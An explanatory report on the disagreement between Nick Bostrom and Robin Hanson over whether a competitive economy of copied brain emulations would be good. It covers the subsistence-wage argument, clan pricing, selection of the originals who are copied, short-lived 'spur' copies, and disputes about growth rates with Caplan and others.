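# Would a Competitive Economy of Brain Emulations Be a Good Future? The Dispute Between Bostrom and Hanson

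## What is a brain-emulation economy, and what do Bostrom and Hanson disagree about?

A brain emulation, called an "em" or, in older writing, an "upload", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to act as that person would. Nobody has built one. A brain-emulation economy is a projected economy in which ems have become cheap enough to take over nearly all paid work. The two best-known accounts come from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has worked on the idea since the early 1990s, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who gave it much of a chapter in *Superintelligence* (2014). They describe much the same economy but disagree about whether it would be good. Hanson thinks most of the lives in it would be worth living. Bostrom thinks nobody has good reason to be confident of that, and he fears that competition might eventually produce a wealthy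 world with no one in it to benefit.

### How an em would work

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told John Horgan that emulating a brain is like moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same things. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged without understanding how it works. Emulating a brain would require cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. None of these is good enough yet, but Hanson expected all of them within roughly a century.

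Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, granted that some people would doubt that an em feels anything, and answered that it must at least act as if it does, since the original brain acted that way. Ems would therefore argue that they have feelings, but they could be wrong. If they felt nothing, their lives would be neither good nor bad. Bostrom and Hanson mostly set this doubt aside for the first ems. Bostrom worries about whether what ems might later turn into would be conscious.

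Almost everything else in the forecast follows from three properties of ems, the most important of which is that they can be copied. An owner with spare hardware can load a copy of an existing em onto it, and the copy starts with the same memories and skills and then diverges. Hanson told Gizmodo that humans "take decades to build" and need to be trained one at a time, and Bostrom estimates that a new human worker takes fifteen to thirty years. An employer who has trained one good em accountant can make as many copies as the hardware will hold. A copy clan is all the ems descended from one original human. A spur is a copy made for a short task and then ended or retired, and Hanson forecasts that spurs will do most of the work.

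Ems can also run at different speeds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. He takes a thousand times human speed as typical. An em at that speed lives through a year in under nine hours. Hanson loosely suggests that the em era might last a calendar year or two, which such an em would experience as one or two thousand years.

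Lastly, ems can live in virtual surroundings, where comfort costs little. Hanson expects them to spend their leisure in places of great beauty and to work in virtual offices plain enough not to distract them. Bostrom's examples of such surroundings are mountaintop palaces and beaches. Both writers nevertheless call ems poor. In a January 2015 discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Hanson explained that ems would be poor in the sense that they would have to work long hours to survive, though they need not be hungry, cold or sick. He puts the working day at perhaps twelve hours. An em would therefore mainly lack free time, along with any cushion against losing its job.

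### Poverty and power in an em economy

A subsistence wage only just covers the cost of staying in existence, which for an em is mainly the rent of hardware, energy and cooling. A population that grows until its typical income falls to that level is in a Malthusian condition, named after the economist Thomas Malthus. Over the long run, average income can rise only if the economy grows faster than the population (Bostrom 2009). Most humans lived close to subsistence before the Industrial Revolution, but the economy has since grown faster than the population. Ems could bring back the Malthusian condition, because factories can make new workers as fast as new machines, and competition among copies would push wages down towards the cost of running one.

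That prediction assumes that nobody can stop the copying. In a multipolar outcome, many competing agents hold power and none can control the rest. A singleton, by contrast, is a single decision-making body strong enough to solve the world's main coordination problems. It could be a world government, a very powerful AI, or even a moral code with enough force behind it. The future under a singleton depends almost entirely on its goals, while a multipolar future depends on how the agents interact, which is why economics is relevant to it.

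### From 1994 to 2016

Hanson drafted the first version of his em scenario over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate study in economics, and the magazine *Extropy* published it the following year. It already covered most of the later dispute, including fast copying, falling wages, and a return of Darwinian selection among values, which would favour people who "value life even when life is hard". Hanson acknowledged ugly possibilities, such as that thieves might steal a single copy of an em and torture millions of its duplicates into working as slaves. He still concluded that total wealth would rise and that almost everyone could end up better off, provided governments accepted ems, or at worst taxed them, and did not try to delay or segregate them.

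Ten years later the bioethicist James Hughes attacked the essay in his book *Citizen Cyborg*, calling its future a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson answered on a mailing list in March 2006, and the two argued into April. The transcript, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007), is still one of the clearest sources on how Hanson sees his own work. In his closing remarks, Hughes recommended Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution" as a more careful response to Hanson than his own. That essay describes two unattractive results of unchecked competition. In one, people outsource so much of their minds that little is left of them. In the other, agents who give up everything that makes life meaningful outcompete those who keep it. Bostrom suggested a singleton as the remedy.

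Bostrom returned to these fears in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. Hanson then published a book-length forecast in June 2016 and an enlarged edition in 2018.

### The model they share

Bostrom's model assumes light regulation, well-protected property and a fairly quick arrival of cheap digital minds. He says this type of model is most closely associated with Hanson, and the two draw many of the same conclusions. Human wages collapse, though humans who own capital may become very rich. Employers copy the most willing workers, and many copies last a day or less. Their views on slavery are also close. Bostrom argues that at subsistence it hardly matters whether a worker is owned or hired, because either way the worker gets only the necessities. Hanson argues that low wages take away most of the profit in owning slaves, though he rejects the idea that a poor worker's life is like a slave's.

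They do differ on some matters of fact, and much of the later argument depends on one of these, which is how far an em's mind can be changed. Hanson assumes that brains are so complex and so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. His ems therefore remain recognisably human, with friendships and pride in their work. Bostrom expects an em's mood to be easy to adjust, by the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and he takes seriously the possibility that engineers will separate minds into parts and recombine them. We can use what we know about human workers as evidence about ems if Hanson is right, but that evidence is weak if Bostrom is.

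They also disagree about how long power would stay divided. Bostrom thinks a second technological leap could give one party control of everything. *Superintelligence* devotes little space to multipolar futures, and *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, describes Hanson as "perhaps the loudest proponent" of the view that such futures are more likely. Hanson's forecast also depends on other kinds of AI being less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. The progress of AI since 2016 makes that order of events much harder to believe. This weakens Hanson's book as a prediction, but it doesn't affect the question of whether such an economy would be good if it did come about.

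### Forecast and endorsement

Economists distinguish positive analysis, which predicts likely outcomes, from normative analysis, which designs and recommends choices, as Hanson explains in a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy. He told Hughes that the 1994 essay was mainly positive, and that his purpose was "to paint as realistic a picture as possible", attractive or not. On this view, a reader should judge the forecast by whether it follows from sound economics, not by Hanson's values or their own. Similarly, leaving out regulation is not a recommendation against it. Hanson explains in *Disagreement Case Study* that economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first, as a baseline for comparison with more regulated ones.

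Hanson had called his scenario a dawn and told readers that nearly everyone could gain from it. Hughes thought this was about as free of value judgements as Marx's *Das Kapital*. By the end he accepted Hanson's assurance that his focus had been academic, but he still doubted that the exercise contained no advocacy.

The distinction seems sound, and Hanson can fairly apply it to his forecast, but he isn't neutral about the result. In the exchange with Hughes, he said that creating creatures with lives worth living is a moral good, and that this counts against policies that would raise em wages by preventing most ems from existing. In an evaluation chapter of *The Age of Em*, he judges that the em world does well by utilitarian standards, meaning by how many creatures find their lives worth living. A reader can accept either his forecast or this favourable verdict without the other. Hanson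 also qualifies the verdict. He told Hughes that he knew the scenario was scary, and to readers who study em lives in detail and still want to disown such descendants, he says "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

Bostrom's verdict is also more guarded than is often assumed. He writes that the competitive society is "not necessarily attractive, nor long-lasting". When he supposes that anxious, joyless workers might be the most productive, he adds that he is claiming only that we don't know this to be false. If joyful eagerness turned out to be the most productive state of mind, he says, the em economy "could be quite paradisiacal". The gloomier passages also reflect the subject of *Superintelligence*, which the website for his next book, *Deep Utopia*, describes as what might happen if AI development goes wrong. He also doesn't think that ems matter less than people. In chapter 11, he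 suggests that the welfare of the working machines could be the most important thing about the outcome, because there would be so many of them. The later paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* treats it as a relatively uncontroversial assumption that digital minds could have at least the moral status of humans.

Bostrom and Hanson disagree partly because they compare the em world with different things, so the same em world could meet Hanson's standard but not Bostrom's. Bostrom counts missing out on something better as an enormous loss, even if ems are reasonably happy. Hanson mostly asks whether ems would be glad to exist, and whether our era would look any better to them than theirs does to us.

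Bostrom and Hanson seem to have had no sustained published exchange about the value of em lives, although Hanson was for years a research associate at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. Bostrom uses Hanson's model in chapter 11 but doesn't address Hanson's case that em lives would be good. The reading group printed Hanson's plea for a fair hearing as "another view" beside its summary of Bostrom, but Hanson had addressed it to hasty critics in general. Most of the argument has come from other people, first Hughes and then the economist Bryan Caplan, who criticised the reasoning in Hanson's book at Econlib (2016), and the blogger Scott Alexander, who shares Bostrom's fear that love and art may not be economically worthwhile. This report therefore partly reconstructs the dispute by comparing Bostrom's and Hanson's separate writings. They disagree on four questions.

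1. Would ems be happy? Hanson expects so, since productive people today tend to be happier. Bostrom answers that owners would choose whichever mood yields the most work, and that nobody knows which mood that is.

2. Is a life at subsistence worth living, in the sense of being better for the one who lives it than no life at all? Hanson gives great weight to what ems themselves would say, and he expects most of them to say yes. The difficulty is that employers would have selected them partly for their willingness to say it.

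3. Can numbers make up for quality? On the total view, a population's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it. It follows that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Hanson told Hughes that it "has never seemed repugnant to me". Hughes held that only existing people have rights, and that we have no duty to create more. Bostrom does not argue the point in chapter 11.

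4. Should we accept values that competition has changed? Hanson has expected since 1994 that copying would spread the outlook of the few people most willing to work for little, and he asks us to hear such descendants out before we disown them. Bostrom sees no guarantee that friendship, music or even consciousness would survive the same process, and he wants somebody to keep the power to intervene if they start to disappear.

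## Why would wages fall to subsistence once minds can be copied?

All four disputes rest on the premise that most ems would be poor. Hanson argued for this in 1994 by imagining an em who works as a contract lawyer and is offered money to cover the making of a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and anything else that two people can't both have, so the copy would start with her skills and little more. Hanson supposes she might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living.

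That depends largely on pay. The copy can earn a lawyer's wage, and it needs enough to cover its hardware and whatever else makes life acceptable to it. It doesn't need savings. If the going wage is comfortably above the minimum, a lender can advance the price of the hardware, and the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down a little. Unless somebody forcibly prevents it, copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest sum that any capable em will accept:

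*w* → min (*h* + *m*)

Here *w* is the wage, *h* is the rent of an em's hardware, and *m* is the extra income an em requires before she'll agree to be copied. The minimum is over all ems who can do the job. Much of *m* would probably go on free time, because somebody has to pay for an em's hardware even while she rests.

Suppose that hardware costs $1 a year, and that three ems are equally good at contract law.

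| Lawyer | Extra income she requires (*m*) | Lowest wage she accepts (*h* + *m*) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $99 | $100 |
| Beth | $19 | $20 |
| Cora | $2 | $3 |

At a wage of $120, all three agree to be copied. Below $100 Ana stops, and her existing copies must leave the trade or put up with a life she wouldn't have chosen for them. Beth stops below $20. Cora keeps making copies until the wage falls to $3, of which $1 pays for hardware. By then every contract lawyer is Cora or one of her copies. There are far more lawyers than before, but Ana and Beth have no work unless some other trade pays what they require.

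Ana and Beth can't stop wages from falling by refusing to make copies. In an ordinary labour market, a person who accepts very low pay can fill only one job, so employers must offer enough to attract other people. Cora can fill every job with copies of herself. Hanson's argument therefore requires only a few willing ems, provided there are enough that they can't conspire to keep wages up.

The example assumes equal ability, but Hanson measures these wages by the work done, not the time spent. An em who requires $5 a year and does twice as much work as Cora would displace her, because the same output would cost only $2.50. Being in a trade that no em has yet learned would not protect a worker either, because investors can pay for copies to learn it if the wage more than covers an em's minimum plus the cost of learning. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson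 adds that talent would no longer earn much of a premium, since the most skilled ems could be as plentiful as any others. Employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, because lawyers would no longer be so much more expensive.

Total wealth can rise while income per head falls sharply. Suppose clients who hired 1,000 lawyers at $100 would hire 100,000 at $3. Total pay rises from $100,000 to $300,000, and average pay falls by 97 per cent. If clients hired only 10,000, total pay would fall too, but the clients would still gain more than the original lawyers lost. They would save $97 on each of the first 1,000 lawyers, and they would hire the rest only because the work was worth at least $3 to them. Hanson doesn't think the lower average is bad for the ems who cause it. He thinks Cora has shown that she prefers many poorer copies to one richer self, much as parents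 choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

### How low could wages go?

Hanson gives two possible reasons why wages would stop falling. Copying reaches a limit set by values when almost no capable em thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. In the example, this happens at $3, even if a Cora could survive and work well on $1.50. Copying reaches a limit set by subsistence when any further cut in an em's standard of living would damage her work so much that she could no longer earn enough for even that lower standard.

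Hanson thinks that few of the people who would make productive ems would work for subsistence pay. If ems had the same mix of values as people do now, wages would therefore stop falling before they reached subsistence. But he expects the mix to change, because those willing to work for the least pay would be copied most.

Hanson still doesn't expect ems to become as poor as possible. Ems who copied themselves because they liked having copies would become numerous for a while, but they would lose out to lineages that invested for the highest long-term return. Such a lineage would pay for leisure wherever rest improved the work enough to cover its cost, and would cut what he calls "frills". So *m* would end up near the amount that pays for itself. It could include sleep, breaks and decent surroundings, but not a free afternoon that did nothing for output.

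Economic historians also use "subsistence" to mean the income at which birth rates equal death rates, as Gregory Clark defines it in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*. In a society with few births or many deaths, this income could be fairly high rather than at the edge of starvation. For ems, the corresponding income is the one at which making another copy is no longer profitable for anyone.

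### Bostrom's clans

Bostrom reaches much the same result in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, but he starts from population growth. Some human groups, such as the Hutterites, encourage very large families. If nothing else changed, they would make up more and more of the population, until it outgrew the economy and most people were too poor to raise more than about two children.

For humans this is a remote prospect. The historian Bret Devereaux points out in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) that the world's population rose almost continuously from the beginning of farming, and that farmers were still spreading into new land when the industrial revolution changed economic conditions. He thinks the Malthusian long run is so long that it almost doesn't matter. But Bostrom argues that a population of digital minds could double in minutes and would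 soon use up all the available hardware.

He thinks private property might protect some people, and he explains how with a simple model. Several clans, by which he means any closed communities and not only copy clans, start with different amounts of property and choose different policies:

- Some spend what they have. Their descendants must live on wages, or die if they can't earn enough.
- Some invest but put no limit on reproduction. Their numbers grow until members are so poor that they die almost as fast as they reproduce. From then on, the clan grows only as fast as its resources.
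- Some keep their numbers growing more slowly than their capital. These clans get larger and also richer per head.

If a restrained clan's capital grows by 10 per cent a year and its membership by 5 per cent, its wealth per member rises by nearly 5 per cent a year. The wages its members could earn would still be low, because the other clans' copies have already driven them down. Ana's clan could live well in an economy full of Coras, but only by living off its capital.

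Redistribution removes this protection. If a government taxes the restrained clans to support the spenders and the fast reproducers, the fast reproducers can afford more copies, which then need support too. In the limiting case, everyone in every clan gets only a subsistence income. Bostrom points out that the children and copies who need help have done nothing wrong, which makes it hard to refuse them. He and Carl Shulman write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that Malthusian growth would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". The alternative, as summarized in *Superintelligence 17*, is for new minds to receive their starting resources from their parents instead of a common pool.

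Bostrom expects that, even with secure property, the clans with the highest savings rates would own more and more of the economy. He describes them as misers "who own half the city and live under a bridge". Humans would probably earn lower returns than machines that can supply both capital and skilled labour, so the human share of the economy might shrink towards zero even as human wealth grew.

### How fast could the economy grow?

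Once ems have filled the spare hardware, their numbers can grow only as fast as factories build more hardware. Hanson therefore begins his estimate of economic growth with how quickly factories could reproduce themselves.

In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines matching their own. He also cites a 3D printer that can make about half its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took as long, or in five weeks if they took ten times as long. He concludes that present manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

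By Hanson's figures, which Bostrom reports in *Superintelligence*, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode, which the world as a whole has not yet fully reached. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Hanson's own range in *The Age of Em* is a week to a month, and he uses one month as his working figure. He calls the historical pattern a weak clue, but one of the few available.

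Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim". At Econlib he listed possible limits on growth, including zoning, regulation, natural resources, location, and any crucial task that ems did badly and slow humans had to do. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning could have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and farming to industry. Obstacles may have delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them. A city or nation that cleared the obstacles to em growth might quickly dominate the world, so somebody would have a strong reason to try.

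Caplan was not persuaded, and wrote in his rejoinder at Econlib that monthly doubling would mean getting past "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He put the odds of monthly doubling at one in a million at most, even if ems existed, and predicted that at least 95 per cent of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says that growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice, and that standard growth models allow far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan has since gone further, saying in Econlib's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, whatever happens with AI.

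An earlier paper of Hanson's shows what such a model looks like. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumed that output depends on general technology, labour, computers and other capital, and gave each input a weight according to how much it contributes. Labour has a weight of 0.25, other capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. While only humans can supply labour, steady growth is

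(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 per cent a year.

Once machines can do every job, labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 per cent a year.

The economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months because cheaper computers now improve 27 per cent of the inputs by weight, instead of 2 per cent, and because the economy can use its output to make more workers. If some jobs, with a weight of 0.05, remained open only to humans, doubling would take 27 months.

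Wages in this model fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, while the population of machine workers doubles roughly every ten months. After 18 months, output has doubled but there are about 3.4 times as many workers, so each gets around 60 per cent of what a worker got before. Human income can rise throughout if humans keep a constant share of the capital.

The one-month figure looks weakly supported. A machine shop that copies its own tools in a month still relies on mines, power stations and chip plants, and the economy can't keep doubling monthly unless they double too. Hanson's historical comparison rests on only two earlier jumps in growth. They are good evidence that growth can jump, but they don't show that people could clear the obstacles within an em era lasting a year or two. Fast ems could think about a copper shortage much faster than humans could, but they couldn't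 speed up mining by the same factor. Even the 18-month figure, which Hanson considers conservative, comes from a model in which new capital is available instantly.

Caplan's certainty isn't well supported either. He names plausible bottlenecks without estimating how much any of them would slow growth, and he is confident mostly because the conclusion sounds strange. If ems could replace workers, the economy seems most likely to grow much faster than it does today but much more slowly than doubling every month. Holden Karnofsky allows for a wider range in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, suggesting that copying people could make the economy double every year or every month until it reached its limits.

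Wages could fall to subsistence at any of these speeds, because copying can keep up with the supply of hardware. Slow construction would make wages fall more slowly, but to the same level. Caplan accepts this part of the argument. He wrote at Econlib that the Malthusian model has been a "colossal failure" for biological humans for centuries but "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds. In another Econlib post, he says he agrees with Hanson that intelligent machines would earn only their subsistence while humans consumed well above it.

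Even very fast growth wouldn't keep ems' wages high, because the number of copies would grow along with the number of computers. Settling space wouldn't keep wages high for long either. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* observed that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially and so eventually outgrow the available space.

### Who wants so many ems?

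Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's posts at Econlib, raised a different difficulty. In Malthus's theory, people have children because they want sex, and the children keep wages low. Ems aren't a side effect of anything enjoyable, so Woolsey asked why anyone would build hardware just to run more free software, and why the humans who owned everything would allow it. He compared the result to Marx's picture of capitalism, in which capital goods serve mainly to produce more capital goods.

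Hanson had already explained what ems would make, in a comment on Caplan's earlier Econlib post. He said a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers and whatever keeps them running. But this doesn't answer Woolsey's other question, which was who would choose to have so many ems.

Wages can fall to subsistence without anyone wanting a large population. If a copy of Cora costs $3 a year and a client will pay $4 for her work, an investor gains by making another copy, however many already exist. Other investors do the same until the wage falls to $3. This only requires that copies be available whenever the wage rises above $3, so even a fairly small em population could be poor.

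Filling the world with ems also requires owners who keep reinvesting. If the humans who owned the hardware spent all their profits on art, travel and human company, the em population would stop growing once it was large enough to supply them. Bostrom's clan model explains why this might not last. Owners who reinvest their profits end up with most of the capital. Woolsey's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that trillions of ems would appear within a few years of the first, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would appear eventually, or that those who did exist would be poor.

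### What if a clan sets the price?

In the example, the wage falls to $3 because each Cora makes her own decisions and undercuts the others. If all the Coras agreed on a price, they could charge just under $20, the lowest wage at which Beth would compete with them. Hanson suggested a similar possibility in 1994: some copy families would centralise decisions about how many copies to make, much as software companies charge more than the cost of another copy.

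The cost of training is a reason not to let wages fall to the cost of hardware. Suppose it costs $1 million to train Cora, and a million copies use the training. Each copy must earn $1 to repay it, plus $3 for hardware, so the necessary wage is $4. If the copies compete with one another down to $3, whoever paid for the training loses the money, and nobody will pay for such training again. Hanson's fuller formula, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, has three parts: the cost of hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and "whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete".

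A clan with no close rival can charge nearly as much as the work is worth to the client. If a second clan would accept $5, the Coras can't charge more than about $5. When each clan sets its members' prices centrally, competition is between clans, and how far wages fall depends on how closely the best clans match one another.

In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft of new text for the paperback of *The Age of Em*, Hanson tried to estimate how much extra leisure the best ems could take. He assumed that employers choose ems from 10 billion humans and that ability varies as wages do now. The best person at a task would then be four or five times as productive as the median, but only a little over 3 per cent more productive than the second best. If their clans (all the copies of each person) competed as hard as they could, the best clan would keep only that small lead, enough for about 20 minutes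 of extra leisure in a ten-hour working day. If the top two clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 extra minutes and the second best 10. Hanson thinks these figures are too low, partly because real abilities vary more at the extremes than he assumed, and he puts the plausible range at two to six extra minutes per hour of work.

So central pricing would make ems a little better off than the simple formula implies, unless many clans formed a cartel. The extra money would also belong to the clan, which might spend it on marketing or new training instead of leisure.

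A clan would also have to hold its own members to the agreed price. A Cora who has lost her job and faces deletion would gain by offering to work for $3, since her training is already paid for. Hanson replies that clans unable to coordinate wouldn't cover their fixed costs and would disappear. That gives us reason to expect surviving clans to be good at controlling their copies, but it doesn't explain how. Clans would need enforceable contracts and very good security, because a single escaped or stolen copy could supply the whole market at the lower price.

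## Who would be copied, and how would they regard work and deletion?

By the time the wage for contract law had fallen to $3, Cora and her copies were doing all the work in that trade. If something similar happens in every trade, a few people like Cora will supply nearly all the world's workers, and em society will depend heavily on what those people are like. Hanson uses data on human workers to describe their abilities, their age and how quickly they tire. He relies mostly on selection to predict their attitudes to low pay, to their own copies and to deletion. Ems with a convenient attitude would cost less or work better, so employers would make more copies of them.

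### The few hundred

In a talk on his book, Hanson said that most ems would probably be copies of the few hundred most productive humans out of seven to ten billion. The typical em would be as exceptional as a Nobel laureate or an Olympic champion is now, and would be aware of it. He expects ems to look back on ordinary humans with nostalgia and perhaps gratitude, but little respect.

The very first ems would be an odder group. Hanson told the writer Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that a company that had just spent billions on the technology would want workers it could rent to as many customers as possible. It would choose lawyers and software engineers over chief executives, because few firms need another chief executive. The first scans would probably destroy the brain, so the company would also need volunteers. It could scan only people it knew of, in places that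 allowed scanning.

As em jobs grew less like human ones, experience in a human profession would lose its value, and employers would look for younger originals, who adapt more easily. Hanson concludes that em firms would ask the parents of very promising young children for permission to scan them destructively. In 1994 he had doubted that early technology could model how a child's brain develops, so these scans would probably have to wait. Most later ems would remember a human childhood followed by a long life as an em. Firms could spend heavily on training a few ems, since they would copy only the best.

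Hanson infers the typical em's character from traits associated with productivity today. He expects ems to be clever, conscientious, workaholic, married and religious. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says he used many dozens of articles on what makes workers productive. He also expects most working ems to be near their most productive age, because a firm can save a copy of a worker at her peak and start again from it when later copies become less productive. He put the peak at 40 to 50 in the talk and at 50 or more in his summary of the book.

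Hanson takes some of his evidence on age from artists. In a passage quoted in Alexander's *Book Review*, he reports that painters who work experimentally do their best work at about 46 to 52, and experimental novelists at 38 to 50. Conceptual artists, who start from a clear idea and carry it out, peak earlier, painters at 24 to 34 and novelists at 29 to 40. The peak age therefore depends a great deal on the kind of work. It seems fairly safe to predict that most ems would be near their peak, but there could be many trades in which the peak is 30.

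Hanson himself calls his predictions about marriage and religion weak. A reviewer of his book on the site Hardcover pointed out that individual peculiarities matter more than overall trends when nearly everyone descends from a few hundred people. Religious workers may be slightly more productive on average across millions of people, but if the world's best plumber happened to be an atheist bachelor, there could be a billion atheist bachelor plumbers.

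### How willing, and how docile?

An outstanding lawyer who refuses to have copies who would live in poverty leaves no copies, so employers must select for willingness as well as ability. Hanson argued in 1994 that investors would speed up this selection. Lenders financing new copies would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they would be the most likely to repay. An em also passes on her values far more reliably than a parent does, since her copy starts with all of them.

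Hanson later gave a milder account in a comment on *Superintelligence 18*, where he called it fanciful to think that employers would select for people eager to donate everything they had. He argued that employers would need only people who accept that their copies will earn low wages, and that if many people do, employers would lose little ability by selecting for them. If one person in ten agreed, employers choosing from 10 billion humans would still have a billion candidates. If only one in a million agreed, they would have 10,000, and the best of those at a given job might fall well short of the best in the world. Hanson has no survey of how many people would agree, and people's answers today might not predict their choices once copying was normal.

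Caplan thinks selection would go much further. He asked at Econlib why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, ordinary people would be a poor guide to ems, and most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth. In a later Econlib post (2016), he added that humans would treat ems much as they treat video game characters, and that docility would be profitable.

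Hanson replied that he had found no research showing that robot-like workers are the most productive in modern jobs, and that Caplan had cited none. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he also pointed out that submission at work and working hours have already varied widely. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet people don't regard them as robot-like.

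Hanson and Caplan largely agree on the direction of change. Hanson told Fitch that humans domesticated themselves during the farming era much as they domesticated dogs, becoming more docile and smaller-brained, and that schools and large organisations still reward people who do as they are told. He expects ems to be even more conformist, and probably less creative. But in *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson describes Caplan's ems as having no personality in the human sense and never disagreeing with one another.

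The research Hanson cites can't rule out Caplan's prediction of robot-like ems, because nobody has ever picked a few hundred workers from billions partly for their obedience. But Caplan's employers would also need people who are among the best in the world at their jobs, and some jobs require disagreement. A contract lawyer who never disagreed with anyone would be of little use. Selection for docility would probably make ems more compliant than most of us without removing the traits their work requires.

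### Back to the values of farmers

Hanson expects poverty to change ems' values as well. In his account of history, foragers mostly did what came naturally to them. Farming required people to accept things foragers would have found alien, including property, marriage, slavery and much greater inequality. Farming societies got them to do so through religion and strong pressure to conform. Industry then made people rich enough to resist this pressure, which Hanson thinks explains much of the drift since then towards democracy, leisure and smaller families.

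An em on a subsistence wage has no savings to fall back on if she offends her employer or her clan. Hanson therefore predicts that ems would return to something like farmers' values, with more religion and less democracy. Humans living on their investments would continue to drift away from those values.

Hanson's historical evidence supports his prediction only if a particular theory about what caused the changes is right, and he told Fitch that the theory was "certainly questionable (but plausible-enough)". Caplan, at Econlib, denies that poorer people are more conservative in general. He says richer people and societies are more liberal on social matters but more conservative on economic ones. Since Hanson's prediction is mostly about social attitudes, Caplan's objection weakens it less than it might seem to.

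A greater difficulty is that the farming era changed the values of whole populations over thousands of years, as each generation grew up under its rules. Ems would be copied from a few hundred very successful people, many raised in rich and fairly liberal societies, and would inherit their convictions along with their skills. For Hanson to be right, either poverty would have to change the minds of adults, or clans with conformist founders would have to outcompete the rest. Both are possible, but neither follows from what happened to farmers.

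### Living among copies

The prediction that ems would get along with their own copies is even less well supported. Hanson expects members of a copy clan to trust one another more than relatives do, and to rely on the clan for finance, law and politics. They could also learn from each other's lives. An em thinking of marrying could check how the same marriage had turned out for older copies of the couple.

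Hanson admitted to Fitch that he had "really struggled with" the question of how ems would feel about their copies, because no present relationship is much like it. He thought copies might see each other as rivals, and that clans would try to prevent this. A clan might keep its members from meeting and advise each of them through a voice in her ear. The closest human evidence he offered, in 1994, was that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart. He inferred that an em with a million copies would try hard to be different from them. Twins do show that people can tolerate a close likeness, but not how people would react to competing for work with a million copies of themselves.

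### A spur's working day

Suppose Cora wakes up rested, and her clan runs 1,000 copies of her from that moment. Each copy works on a contract for two hours. Then 999 of them end, and the remaining Cora has 14 hours of leisure and eight hours of sleep. The next morning her clan repeats this. Hanson's own example is a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years.

The thousand Coras do 2,000 hours of work between them. Including the survivor's 14 hours of leisure, they are awake for 2,014 hours that day and spend more than 99 per cent of that time working. Yet every one of them remembers a life made up mostly of leisure. Hanson says the plumber is fooling himself a little but would know the truth if asked.

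Spurs also save a lot of money. Without them, an em who works 12 hours a day needs hardware for all 24, or two hours of hardware for each hour of work. Cora's clan, which uses spurs, needs 2,022 hours of hardware for 2,000 hours of work. If copying is cheap, the clan can charge about half as much, and clans that refuse to use spurs will lose any work that spurs can do. Competition won't eliminate the survivor's free time, because that time adds less than 1 per cent to the clan's costs.

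Hanson uses research on fatigue to estimate how long a spur would last. According to the studies he cites in a passage quoted in the *Book Review*, mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent for each minute of rest. An hour's work lowers performance by about 6 per cent, and a six-minute break restores it. Breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day, and people need one every hour or two. Hanson concludes that firms would design many tasks to take about an hour and that many spurs would last about that long, ending before they needed a break.

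These figures are better evidence for his estimate of how long spurs would last than for using spurs at all. Skipping the breaks lets a firm get 66 minutes of work from hardware that would otherwise yield 60, a gain of 10 per cent. Most of the saving in Cora's case comes from having many workers share one night's sleep and one evening off.

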